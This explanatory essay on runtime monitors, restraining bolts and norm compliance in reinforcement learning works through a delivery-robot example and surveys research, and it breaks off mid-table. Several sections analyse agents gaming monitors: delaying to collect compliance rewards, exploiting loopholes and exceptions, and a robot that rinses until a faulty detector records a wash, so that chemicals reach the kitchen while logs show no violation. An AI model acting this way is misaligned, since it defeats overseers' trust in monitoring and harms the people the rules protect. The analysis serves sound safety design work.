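People can usually read the monitor's state whether or not the agent can. MASA, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, logs the automaton's state at every step. Anyone who compares the log with the delivery robot's movements can count how often the robot entered the kitchen while contaminated. If the agent receives the state, people can also check how its actions depend on that state.

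How easily people can do this depends partly on the format of the monitor state. MASA can give the state its own entry in the agent's observation, called "automaton". It can also combine the monitor state q and the agent's location s into a single number, q × n + s, where n is the number of locations. With five locations, the number 7 stands for monitor state 1 at location 2. The agent receives the same information either way, but a person has to decode the combined number.

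### Listing the robot's choices

Suppose the delivery robot passes through the chemical store on half of its trips and has learned to wash only 95% of the time when it reaches the corridor contaminated. Its choices depend only on its location and the monitor state, so a table of the seven possible pairs describes its behaviour completely.

| Location | Monitor state | What the robot does | Chance that the trip ends in a violation |
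|---|---|---|---|
| depot | clean | sets off by whichever route is open | 2.5% |
| store | contaminated | goes on to the corridor | 5% |
| corridor | clean | enters the kitchen | 0% |
| corridor | contaminated | washes (95%) or enters the kitchen (5%) | 5% |
| washroom | clean | returns to the corridor | 0% |
| kitchen | clean | trip over | 0% |
| kitchen | violated | trip over | 100% |

The fault is in the fourth row. A list sorted by location alone would hide the fault, because it would show only that the robot washes on 47.5% of trips. A robot that washed on a random 47.5% of trips would look the same in that list but would break the rule on 26% of its trips.

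Software can fill in and search the table for a neural network with thousands of possible inputs. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) did this for a network that decides how to maintain three bridges over 20 years. Its inputs include the remaining budget and the position in a four-year budget cycle, which serve much the same purpose as a monitor state. Gross's software labelled each of 27,856 reachable states with the network's choice. The most common choice, minor repairs to two bridges and major repairs to the third, appeared in 33.6% of the states. The network chose to work on at least one bridge in every state.

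### Computing the violation probability

Once training ends and the policy π stops changing, the product MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities:

P((s, q), (s′, q′)) = the sum over all actions a of π(a | s, q) × Tr′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)).

Let x(s, q) be the probability of eventually reaching the violated state from (s, q). It is 1 if q is already violated and 0 if no path leads there. Everywhere else, it is the average of x over the possible next pairs, weighted by their probabilities. For the robot,

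x(corridor, contaminated) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

x(depot, clean) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.025.

The robot therefore breaks the rule on 2.5% of its trips. Trial runs can only estimate this figure, and it would take about 94,000 of them to get within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence. If the robot washes with probability w when contaminated, it breaks the rule on 0.5 × (1 − w) of its trips, so it must raise w to at least 98% to meet a limit of 1%.

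Programs called probabilistic model checkers solve these equations for much larger chains. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) presents a method for policies that choose partly at random, as this robot does. For the bridges, Gross computed a 3.55% chance that at least one would fail within 20 years with the trained network, while the best possible policy would avoid failure altogether. The calculation took less than a minute because it left out states that the network never reaches. The result is exact for the model, but Gross made up some of the deterioration rates, so it doesn't predict how real bridges would fare. The robot's 2.5% similarly depends on the assumption that half of its trips pass through the store.

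The model must also update the monitor at the same moment as the running system. In MASA's product construction, the automaton reads the facts of the state the agent is leaving, but the automaton whose state the agent sees reads the facts reported after the step. The product construction would therefore register the delivery robot's breach one step after the robot entered the kitchen. If the model ended the trip on entry, it would never register the breach, and the computed violation probability would be zero.

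These checks don't require the agent to see the monitor state. A robot that sees only its location and has no memory also turns the product into a Markov chain. Checking is harder when the agent has a memory, because the chain must then include everything the memory might contain. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, notes that the COOL-MC software accepts only policies without memory, and suggests encoding the relevant history in the current state. A visible monitor state does this, so the agent can respond to the past and people can still check it.

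### Checking what the rewards favour

Designers can do a similar calculation before training to find out whether the rewards favour compliance. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) define an agent's obligations as whatever every optimal policy for its rewards ensures. Their program finds an optimal policy, deletes every transition that the policy doesn't use, and runs a model checker on what remains. On a 50,000-state model of a cart balancing a pole, the checks they list took 20 to 25 seconds each.

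With a penalty of 30, the delivery robot's optimal policy always washes when contaminated, so the check succeeds. With a penalty of 3, going straight in is worth 7 and washing first is worth 6, so the optimal policy breaks the rule on every contaminated trip. The designer learns this without training a robot. But a successful check doesn't show whether a particular trained robot has found the optimal policy, and the robot that washes 95% of the time hasn't found it.

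One of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's examples also shows how an agent can do worse without a monitor state. A drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital, and may fly over a playground if it visits a checkpoint for a cargo inspection. A policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40, while one that avoided the playground earned almost 120. They explain that the drone couldn't change its policy after the inspection to take the faster route. One extra bit recording whether the cargo had been inspected would let it do so.

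That bit would also make the rule more precise. Their formula says that if the drone is likely to fly over the playground, it must also be likely to visit the checkpoint at some point, so a drone that crossed the playground first and went to the checkpoint afterwards could satisfy it. A monitor can instead enter its violated state whenever the drone crosses the playground before an inspection, and the model checker then only has to compute the probability of reaching that state.

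### Changing the state that the agent sees

A robot that washes at the right times may be using the monitor state or something that correlates with it, such as the length of the trip. Testers can find out which by changing the displayed state in a simulation while keeping everything else the same, including the real monitor.

If people make the display read clean on every trip, a robot that relies on the display will never wash, and its violation probability will rise from 2.5% to 50%. If the robot relies on trip length instead, the probability will stay at 2.5%. A probability between these values suggests that it uses both.

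Gross ran a test of this kind on the bridge network by setting its year input to always indicate one of the last four years of the plan. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. Gross concludes that the network had learned to cut back on maintenance near the end, because a bridge failure after year 20 does not reduce its reward. People could not have learned this from the network's average reward.

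Such tests are easiest to interpret when the false input is one that the agent could have met in training. In another test, Gross fixed the input for the position in the budget cycle at a single value throughout. But the year determines that position, so the two inputs contradicted each other about three quarters of the time. The chance of exhausting the budget varied more than thirtyfold between the four values tested, but this may partly reflect how the network reacts to impossible inputs. For the same reason, testers of the delivery robot should change the display in the corridor, where it can show either "clean" or "contaminated", rather than in the store, where "clean" is impossible.

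Removing an input can also show how much an agent relies on it. Gross's sepsis study examined a network that chose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated patients. In the simulation, 87.5% of its patients survived, the most any policy can achieve. But when Gross removed the inputs one at a time, the one that mattered most was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, not a measure of the patient's condition. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, which worked in this simulation but could fail with other patients.

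### When the record is inside the network

An uninformed agent with memory may keep an equally good record of the past, but the record consists of unlabelled numbers inside a network. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the true automaton state from those numbers.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* applied probes to agents trained on 153 small automata with hidden states. A probe counted as successful if it closed at least half the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy. Probes failed for 106 of the automata, although the networks were capable of representing the states. Failure was most common for permutation automata, at 86 out of 103. In these, no event leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent can never safely forget what came before. Probes still failed for 20 of the 50 other automata.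 The delivery robot's monitor belongs to this easier group, because a wash leads to clean from both clean and contaminated.

These failures matter less for agents that perform well. Agents earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on only 28 of the automata, and the probe succeeded for 26 of those. Someone who inspects a competent agent with memory therefore has a fair chance of finding the state, at least in tasks this small.

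Finding the state in the network's activations doesn't show that the agent uses it. The same study tested this on one task by editing the activations so that the probe would read a different state. Across five training runs, the agent switched to the action appropriate to the new state in 4% to 47% of cases. Random edits of the same size had this effect in 4% to 7% of cases, and in two of the runs the targeted edits did no better. With a visible monitor state, testers can run the equivalent experiment by changing one labelled input.

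Another approach is to convert the network into an automaton, which *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) shows how to do for trained recurrent policies. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the smallest equivalent automaton isn't always the clearest, because it can merge states that have different meanings. They simplify the automaton only in ways that preserve the policy's main decision points. Someone still has to work out which of its states, if any, means "contaminated".

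An agent that sees the monitor state can cause the same problems if it also has a memory, because it may keep a second record alongside the monitor's. The table of choices is complete only if the policy has no other access to the past.

### How well people understand the display

Some monitor states are easier to read than others. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses monitors whose state is the part of the task that remains, for example "visit D three more times". Agents that received this state in coded form learned a small grid task that agents without it failed to learn reliably. But because these monitors can store numbers, they can have infinitely many states, and then nobody can list the agent's behaviour in each one. Ordinary automata can also become too large to read when a designer combines several rules,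 because each combination of states needs its own row for every location where it can occur.

In two studies, people often misjudged rules written in formal logic, which researchers often assume people can understand. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a rule would guarantee that a team of robots won a game of capture the flag. Participants chose between three answers and were right 45% of the time. Showing the rule as a formula, as indented text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants tended to approve rules that allowed the team to lose, and were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether learning more actively would help. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who learned actively, with or without feedback,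 and people who didn't.

These participants had to work out everything that a rule allows, which is harder than reading "contaminated" and predicting that a wash comes next. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested something closer to that easier task. Its 20 participants answered questions about how several agents coordinated their work, and did better with a diagram summarising the agents' plans than with a separate graph of each agent's policy. This suggests that the form of the display matters, but neither this study nor the two on formal rules compared people's predictions with and without the monitor state. Such a comparison would show whether the display helps anyone other than the experts who run the model checker.

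The display shows only what the monitor has recorded, so a reader can't use it to tell a false wash reading from a real wash. The 2.5% in the table is the probability that the monitor records a violation, which may differ from the probability that chemicals reach the kitchen.

The display doesn't reveal the agent's reasons either. If changing the display from clean to contaminated makes the robot wash, the testers know that the state affects its choice, but not whether it would still run a full wash if it discovered that a one-second rinse also changed the display back to clean.

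## Satisfying the monitor while defeating the rule's purpose

A robot that runs a one-second rinse satisfies a badly worded rule without tricking any sensor. An agent can do this more subtly when a rule applies only under certain conditions. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld give the example of a car that must stop at a crossing if pedestrians are present. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the car complies at every moment when no pedestrians are around. If a monitor rewards the car for each moment of compliance, the car gets more reward by staying on the road than by reaching its destination.

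### Paying for compliance pays for delay

The original restraining bolt rewards the agent at every step at which a formula holds. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) writes a conditional rule as always (β → φ), where β is the condition and φ is what the rule then requires. The paper proves that the automaton stays in an accepting state for as long as β is false, so the agent keeps getting rewards during that time. In the paper's experiments, agents went round in circles to collect these rewards.

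The worked example is a merchant in a small grid world. It starts in an area where bandits attack, and can fight its way out, take ore from a rock and sell it at a market. It also passes a tree, but the rule forbids taking wood. Taking a resource earns 50, selling one earns 100, and the bolt adds a reward of r for every step of compliance. Instead of fighting, the merchant can keep trying to run away from the bandits, which never works in this world. After 15 attempts, the episode ends with a penalty of 50.

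The table gives the value of four policies with γ = 0.9. Neufeld and colleagues compare the first three.

| Policy | Task rewards | Bolt's payments if a breach costs one payment | Bolt's payments if a breach ends them |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes only ore and sells it | 75.4 | 6.51r | 6.51r |
| takes ore and wood and sells both | 143.0 | 5.86r | 3.44r |
| stays with the bandits until the run ends | −10.3 | 7.94r | 7.94r |
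| stays for 14 steps, then takes only ore and sells it | 17.2 | 9.20r | 9.20r |

The merchant leaves the wood alone only if the first policy is worth more than the second, which requires r > 50 + 100γ⁶ = 103.14 in the calculation by Neufeld and colleagues. It finishes its trip only if the first policy is also worth more than the third, which requires r < 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions.

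The lower bound is calculated as if a breach loses the merchant only one reward from the bolt, with the automaton returning to an accepting state at the next step. But once the merchant has taken wood, the formula "never take wood" stays false, so the original bolt would give no more rewards for the rest of the run. The merchant then loses six rewards instead of one, which lowers the bound on r to 22.01. The first policy is the best of the three for any r between 22.01 and 59.99.

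But the fourth policy rules out this range. Each step of waiting delays the task rewards, which reduces their value by a tenth, or 7.54 for the first step, but it also adds one more reward from the bolt, worth 0.349r. Waiting therefore increases the agent's total reward once r exceeds 21.62, just below the 22.01 needed to protect the tree. Neufeld and colleagues are right that no value of r works here, though only by a small margin.

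The range of rewards that would work depends on how much the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, any reward between 20.7 and 79.6 would make the merchant leave the tree alone and finish without delay. With γ = 0.95, no reward would do both, because the merchant would leave the tree alone only if the reward were above 23.3 and finish promptly only if it were below 8.8. Designers usually choose a high γ so that the agent plans ahead, but this also makes delay more attractive.

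The merchant doesn't need to see the monitor state to learn any of this. The automaton stays in the same state throughout the wait, and the merchant's location and the damage it has taken are part of the world state. A merchant that can't see the monitor state receives the same payments and can learn the same policy. Seeing the monitor state could even reduce delay after a breach, because the merchant would know that no more payments were coming.

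### Penalising breaches instead

Neufeld and colleagues' normative restraining bolt instead penalizes the agent for breaking a norm. It uses a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the norm is broken. For the ban on wood, the formula is "eventually (at the tree and taking wood)". The delivery robot's monitor works in the same way. For the merchant, the penalty must still exceed 103.14, but it no longer has an upper limit, because the merchant earns nothing by waiting.

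A formula that begins with "eventually" stays true once it has become true, so the automaton must be reset before it can detect a second breach. After most breaches, the bolt returns it to its initial state. If the norm requires the agent to maintain something until a deadline, the bolt instead returns the automaton to its state just before the breach, since the duty still applies. The delivery robot's rule is of this second kind, so after a breach its monitor should return to "contaminated". Returning to "clean" would erase the record of contamination that is still there.

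In one test, the merchant's penalty was 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when bandits attacked. It had to cross one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods, and it then avoided a second. Without the reset, entering the second area would have added no further penalty, and the merchant would have gone in.

The reset also limits what the agent can learn from the monitor. If a norm bans a single act, such as taking wood, the automaton returns to its initial state immediately after every breach. The monitor's state never changes, so an agent that sees it has no more information than one that doesn't. The state is informative only for norms with a pending duty, such as having to reach the market before sunset.

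Penalties don't eliminate all delay. In a later version of the merchant's world, every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. When the only norm was to avoid danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. This delay complies with the norm, and the designer has to decide whether the trip is worth breaking the norm.

### Ranking norms and switching them off

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, let the designer make that decision by ranking the norms. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps a separate value estimate for each objective. An algorithm then computes the penalties as follows:

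1. It finds every policy that would be optimal for some set of penalties.
2. From these, it selects the policies with the fewest breaches of the highest-ranked norm, then narrows them down by the second norm, and so on.
3. It computes the smallest penalties that make the chosen policy better than all the others.

In one test, the merchant's first duty was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid danger. The algorithm set a penalty of 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The lower-ranked duty probably needs the larger penalty because the merchant already earns money by reaching the market but must give up resources to avoid danger. The merchant crossed the one dangerous area in its way and avoided the other. Computing the two penalties for this small grid world took about two and a half hours and needed a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

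In return, the designer has a guarantee that, if the norms don't conflict, an optimal policy minimises the discounted number of breaches of each one. If they do conflict, it minimises breaches of the highest-ranked norm first. However, because of the discounting, an agent that can't avoid a breach gains by postponing it. With γ = 0.9, a breach ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a breach now.

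The agent keeps a separate estimate for each norm, so the designer can also switch a norm off by setting its penalty to zero, and switch it back on later, without retraining. Neufeld and colleagues banned the merchant from taking wood, with a penalty of 88.1, and after 15 steps allowed it to take wood if it was carrying none. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban again.

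The merchant can't make the norms change sooner, because the timing depends only on the clock. It also has little reason to wait for a change. Its estimates are based on continuing to follow the policy it has already learned, so they don't account for a change in the norms. For the same reason, the merchant may not find the best plan after a norm changes, even if its next step is sensible.

### Pac-Man with neural networks

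These methods store separate values for every state, which is impractical in larger worlds. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses neural networks instead and tests them on Pac-Man. The player wins by eating all the food pellets in a maze. It normally loses if it meets a ghost, but after eating a special pellet it can eat ghosts for 200 points each. A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, a permission can exempt blue ghosts, and a "hungry" norm requires the player to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.

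The network receives the monitor state as one input per automaton state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. It also receives 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts. In a second version, the network learns from images of the screen. Three layers turn each image into a list of features, and the network adds the automaton inputs to this list before the final layers.

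The exact calculation of penalties is not feasible here, so Neufeld and colleagues search for good ones. They try 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and score each resulting policy by

average reward / highest possible reward + the sum over all norms of b^rank × (share of possible breaches avoided),

where more important norms have a higher rank and b is 10. A very large b would reproduce a strict ranking. They avoid this because a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions strictly first would never leave the garage. With a moderate b, the search can accept slightly more breaches of one norm in exchange for far fewer of another.

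The table gives averages for 20 trained policies, each tested in 10,000 games. The DQN algorithm estimates the value of each action, and the PPO algorithm adjusts the policy directly.

| Norms | Algorithm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games without the required ghost | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (forbidden ghosts counted as for vegan) | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% | 1,490 |
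| vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| vegan, blue ghosts allowed | DQN | 0.053 | – | 90% | 1,214 |
| hungry | PPO | – | 5.6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| hungry and vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 3.6% | 82% | 909 |
| hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |

The fifth row is close to ideal. The two norms conflict and the hungry norm ranks higher, so the player should eat exactly one ghost. With DQN, training from images produced good results for the vegan norm but no usable policy when the norms conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the penalty for not eating a ghost arrives only when the score reaches 100, so the network struggles to connect it with its cause. The network had the monitor state as an input throughout, so seeing the state was not enough to solve this problem.

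All the agents trained with norms received the monitor state, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it helped them. It can't have helped with the vegan norm, because the reset keeps the state constant. For the hungry norm, the state shows whether the player still has to eat a ghost, but an agent can mostly infer that from the score, which is among the game features.

### Making a norm inapplicable

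An agent can also exploit exceptions to a rule. During COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed to go outside. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term norm avoidance for similar cases in which a learning agent follows the letter of a norm but uses a loophole to get around its purpose.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives a formal definition. The agent avoids a norm if it does what the norm would normally forbid, after something has made the norm inapplicable, and it has no good excuse. There are two excuses:

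- An outside cause made the norm inapplicable, and the agent had no way to reach its goal while complying.
- The agent made the norm inapplicable itself while pursuing a goal by fully compliant means, and no other compliant route would have left the norm in force.

As worded, the definition requires both excuses at once, but in Alcaraz's test cases either one is enough.

In Alcaraz's main example, Pac-Man may not eat any ghost except an orange one next to it, in self-defence. Each ghost is worth 200 points, so Pac-Man gains by seeking out orange ghosts. The exception undoes almost the entire ban on eating orange ghosts, because Pac-Man nearly always has to be next to a ghost before eating it.

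Pac-Man doesn't need the monitor state for this, because it can see where the ghosts are. Both the ban and the exception concern a single step, so the monitor state in a normative restraining bolt would be constant, and withholding it would change nothing.

The designer could make the exception less generous instead. A normative restraining bolt implements an exception as a reward that cancels the penalty. If the reward left a penalty of 400 in place, Pac-Man would lose 200 points overall by hunting down an orange ghost. It would also lose 200 by eating one in self-defence, but that is better than the 500 it loses if a ghost eats it. As with the small penalty for bumps, the designer has to know roughly how much the agent gains from misusing the exception.

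### Teaching the agent who made the norm inapplicable

Alcaraz's own remedy gives the agent more information about the norms. The agent learns separate estimates of how often it will break a norm, how often norms will become inapplicable, and how often it will do what a norm would otherwise forbid. It counts as responsible for a norm becoming inapplicable if another available action would have made that less likely. The agent keeps a record of this responsibility for the rest of the run.

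There are three versions of the method, each of which considers its objectives in a fixed order:

- Lex first minimises breaches. It then minimises forbidden conduct under norms that the agent itself made inapplicable, and only then maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two objectives before reward, which are to reach as many goals as possible and to comply even with norms that no longer apply.
- Lex-O works like Lex-C, but excuses an agent that made a norm inapplicable while properly pursuing another goal.

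Alcaraz compared these with an agent that only maximises reward.

| Situation | Right conduct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's road, so it may use the pavement. There is no detour. | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but with a longer detour. | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| An energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its best amount from a shared pool. | use the best amount and buy nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
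| The same, but the system can leave energy for its neighbours. | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed only when late, and can wait for extra passengers. | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is a goal in itself. | wait, then keep to the speed limit | no | yes | yes | yes |

These results show that the methods work as intended, but they provide little evidence of how the methods would perform in practice. Each case is a tiny world without chance events, built to represent one combination of the factors in the definition. The right answers are also partly a matter of judgement. For example, Alcaraz recommends Lex-C to anyone who thinks the energy system in the fourth case shouldn't buy. The methods consider only what a single agent is responsible for, so two trams could in principle delay each other and both be free to speed.

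An agent that uses one of these methods needs information that the world state may not include. For example, a tram is allowed to speed if a blocked track made it late, but it should not speed if it is late because it served a busy stop. A tram that sees only the clock and its position can't tell these situations apart. A monitor could distinguish them with separate states for "late through outside causes" and "late by choice", and a tram without memory would need to see the monitor's state to act correctly in both.

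### When the trigger lies in the past

The exceptions so far depend on something the agent can see when it uses them, but an exception can also depend on an earlier event that has left no visible trace. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tested an exception of this kind in Pac-Man. A supervisor blocked forbidden moves, much as a shield does, but permitted the least bad move when every available one was forbidden. Under the exception, once Pac-Man had eaten one ghost in violation of the norm, it could eat any others for the rest of the game.

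Under the plain vegan norm, Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, nearly always because ghosts had trapped it. With the exception, it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards taught Pac-Man to play in ways that got it trapped more often, and they propose withholding rewards that result from a breach. The increase from 43 to 55 could be due to chance, but the additional ghosts eaten after the first breach follow directly from the exception.

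The supervisor received the record of the first breach, but the player's policy did not. Pac-Man could still use the exception because the supervisor stopped blocking the moves that the policy already favoured. Even without a supervisor, an agent wouldn't need the record if the same behaviour was best before and after the breach. For example, if only the first ghost eaten incurred a penalty F, a player that ate all four available ghosts would earn 800 − F, and it could do so by following the policy "eat every ghost", which needs no memory.

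The display makes a difference when the agent can't be sure that its attempt to trigger the exception has worked. Suppose the delivery robot has come through the chemical store, and the designer waives the wash for orders that the kitchen confirms as urgent. The robot can request confirmation even if the order isn't urgent, but doing so reduces its reward by 1. The kitchen grants the request with probability g and tells only the monitor, which moves to a new state, "waived". As before, going straight in earns 10 if the rule doesn't apply and −20 if it does, and washing first earns 6.

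| Plan | Average reward | At g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| make no request, wash | 6 | 6 |
| make a request, go straight in regardless | 30g − 21 | −6 |
| make a request, go straight in only if the state is "waived", otherwise wash | 5 + 4g | 7 |

An uninformed robot can't follow the third plan, so it gains from a request only if g is above 0.9. An informed robot gains whenever g is above 0.25. Between these values, only the informed robot exploits the exception. At g = 0.5, it brings chemicals into the kitchen on half of these trips without breaking the rule, while the uninformed robot washes every time. If the kitchen granted every request, both robots would make a request and go straight in.

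Hiding the state would remove this advantage, but it would also prevent the robot from using a waiver for an order that really was urgent. The designer could instead raise the deduction for each request above 4g points, which is 2 points at g = 0.5. An informed robot would then have no reason to make a request for an ordinary order, but it would still make one for an urgent order if fast delivery earned enough extra reward to offset the deduction.

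## When the monitor's event detectors make mistakes

When the kitchen granted a waiver, the monitor recorded it correctly. Real event detectors make mistakes, and a mistake in the agent's favour can help it as much as a waiver. Whether the agent can take advantage of the mistake depends partly on whether it can tell that the mistake has happened, and the monitor state shows this.

### A rinse that sometimes counts as a wash

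Suppose the delivery robot knows it has come through the chemical store. The rule requires a full wash, which reduces the robot's reward by 4 and which the detector always records. The robot can also run a short rinse, which reduces its reward by 1 and leaves the chemicals on its wheels. In this version of the rule, a rinse does not count as a wash, but the detector records it as one with probability e, independently each time. As before, delivery earns 10, and the monitor deducts 30 if the robot enters the kitchen while the recorded state is contaminated. The numbers are illustrative.

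An informed robot can rinse until the display changes to clean and then go in. This takes 1/e rinses on average, so the robot earns 10 − 1/e, compared with 6 for a full wash. Rinsing is better if e is above 0.25.

An uninformed robot can't tell whether a rinse has worked, so it has to choose a number of rinses n blindly. On average it earns

10 − n − 30 × (1 − e)ⁿ.

A single rinse is better than a full wash only if e is above 0.9, two rinses only if it is above 0.74, and three only if it is above about 0.68. Four or more rinses are never better than a full wash, because they cost at least as much.

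| e | Informed robot | Uninformed robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | washes, earns 6 | washes, earns 6 |
| 0.5 | rinses until the display changes, earns 8 | washes, earns 6 |
| 0.75 | rinses until the display changes, earns 8.67 | rinses three times, earns 6.53 |
| 0.9 | rinses until the display changes, earns 8.89 | rinses twice, earns 7.7 |
| 1 | rinses once, earns 9 | rinses once, earns 9 |

At e = 0.5, the uninformed robot's best number of rinses is four, which earns only 4.125, so it washes instead. When e is between 0.25 and 0.68, only the informed robot exploits the detector. It carries chemicals into the kitchen on every trip through the store, while the log records a wash each time and no violations.

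A larger penalty deters the uninformed robot but not the informed one, which never enters the kitchen until the display reads clean. With a penalty of 300, the uninformed robot would rinse only if e were above 0.85, but the informed robot would still rinse if e were above 0.25. To deter the informed robot, the designer has to improve the detector or make each rinse subtract more than 4e from the robot's reward, which is 2 at e = 0.5.

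### Repeated errors and late displays

The errors may not be independent. If a splash on the sensor makes it misread every rinse on a trip, either all the rinses on that trip count or none do. The informed robot should then rinse once and run a full wash if the display hasn't changed. This earns 5 + 4e, which still beats 6 if e is above 0.25. The uninformed robot gains nothing by repeating a rinse, so its threshold rises to 0.9.

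But if the sensor makes the same mistake on every trip, hiding the state doesn't help. An uninformed robot that tries rinsing during training never receives a penalty for it, so both robots learn to rinse once and earn 9.

The designer could also show the state later, for example on a display at the kitchen door. Suppose going back to the washroom from there reduces the robot's reward by 2. If errors are independent and e = 0.5, the robot does best by rinsing twice before each visit to the door, and its average reward is 6.67.

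| Errors on one trip | Display | Informed robot exploits above | Uninformed robot exploits above | Informed robot earns at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | in the washroom | 0.25 | 0.68 | 8 |
| all the same | in the washroom | 0.25 | 0.90 | 7 |
| independent | at the kitchen door | 0.42 | 0.68 | 6.67 |
| all the same | at the kitchen door | 0.50 | 0.90 | 6 |

A late display makes the robot lose more reward on a failed attempt, but still less than it would lose for a breach. The robot can always go back, or abandon the delivery and lose only the 10 it would have earned. Even if going back carried a very large penalty, a robot that could abandon the delivery would exploit independent errors above about 0.54.

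### Comparison with the benefit of telling

The robot in these examples remembers that it crossed the store, so if the detector were perfect, it could work out the monitor state without the display. When the detector is faulty, the robot learns from the display only whether the detector has made a mistake. It can use that information only to exploit the detector's errors or protect itself against them.

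A robot that has forgotten its route also benefits legitimately from the display. If half of its trips pass through the store and it never tries rinsing, it earns 8 with a display in the corridor, 7 with one at the kitchen door and 6 with none. Moving the display from the corridor to the door therefore keeps half of this benefit and makes the detector harder to exploit.

Once the robot discovers rinsing, the corridor display raises its average reward from 6 to 9 at e = 0.5. Skipping unnecessary washes adds 2 points, and rinsing instead of washing adds 1. But chemicals now reach the kitchen on half of all trips. If each contaminated delivery really does 30 points of harm, the average value to the designer is 9 − 15 = −6, compared with 6 if the state stays hidden.

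Detectors also miss real washes, and here the display protects an honest robot. If the detector misses one full wash in ten, an uninformed robot that washes once and goes in earns 6 − 3 = 3 on average, because it sometimes receives an undeserved penalty. An informed robot washes again whenever the display hasn't changed, and earns about 5.6. Honest and dishonest robots thus use the display in the same way, by repeating an action until the state changes. Missed washes also make cheating slightly more attractive because honest washing now earns less, so the informed robot's threshold for rinsing falls from 0.25 to 0.225.

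### The robot that kept digging in one place

An experiment in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) seems at first to show this kind of exploitation. A robot on a small grid has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Delivering gold gives a reward of 1, and reaching the depot without gold ends the run with no reward. Each move carries a penalty of 0.05, but digging has no penalty. The monitor state records whether the robot has found gold. The robot can't see this state, so it estimates it from rough probabilities that each square contains gold.

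One method of estimating, called independent belief updating, treats every dig as new evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of a square that the robot thinks has a 30% chance of containing gold. After k digs there, its estimated probability of having gold is

1 − 0.7ᵏ,

which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The correct figure stays at 30%, because either every dig in that square produces gold or none does.

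In the 2022 experiment, agents using this method performed poorly and usually dug again and again in the same square, which Li and colleagues describe as exploiting errors in the model. This resembles rinsing until the display changes, except that the reward, as they define the problem, depends on the true monitor state, computed from what the robot really dug up. Extra digs raised the robot's estimate but not its reward, and if it reached the depot with worthless ore, it received nothing.

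A theorem in the 2024 paper supports this reading. Li and colleagues prove that changing the estimation method doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, because the agent could compute the estimate from its own history. An agent that learned perfectly would therefore ignore an inflated estimate. Rinsing until the display changes, by contrast, is optimal under the delivery robot's rewards, so better learning would make the robot more likely to do it.

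It is still odd that training on true rewards didn't stop the digging. This is probably because the agents' estimates of future reward were a linear function of the estimated monitor state. A robot at the depot couldn't give less weight to a 97% that came from one square than to a 97% that came from several.

A corrected method, which counted only the first dig in each square, was much more robust. This method requires the robot to recognise when it is in the same place again, which is easy on a grid but hard with camera images. A simpler method treated any square with at least a 50% chance of gold as certain to contain it. This worked while the errors were small but failed once an error put a square on the wrong side of 50%.

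### Learning to estimate the state

The 2024 paper tests three ways of estimating the monitor state. The naive method rounds each uncertain event to true or false and runs the automaton on the result. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each monitor state. Temporal dependency modelling predicts the monitor state directly from the whole history, so it can account for errors that are linked over time. This means training a recurrent network on examples labelled with the true state, except in the gold-mining task, where a hand-written correction was enough.

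| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
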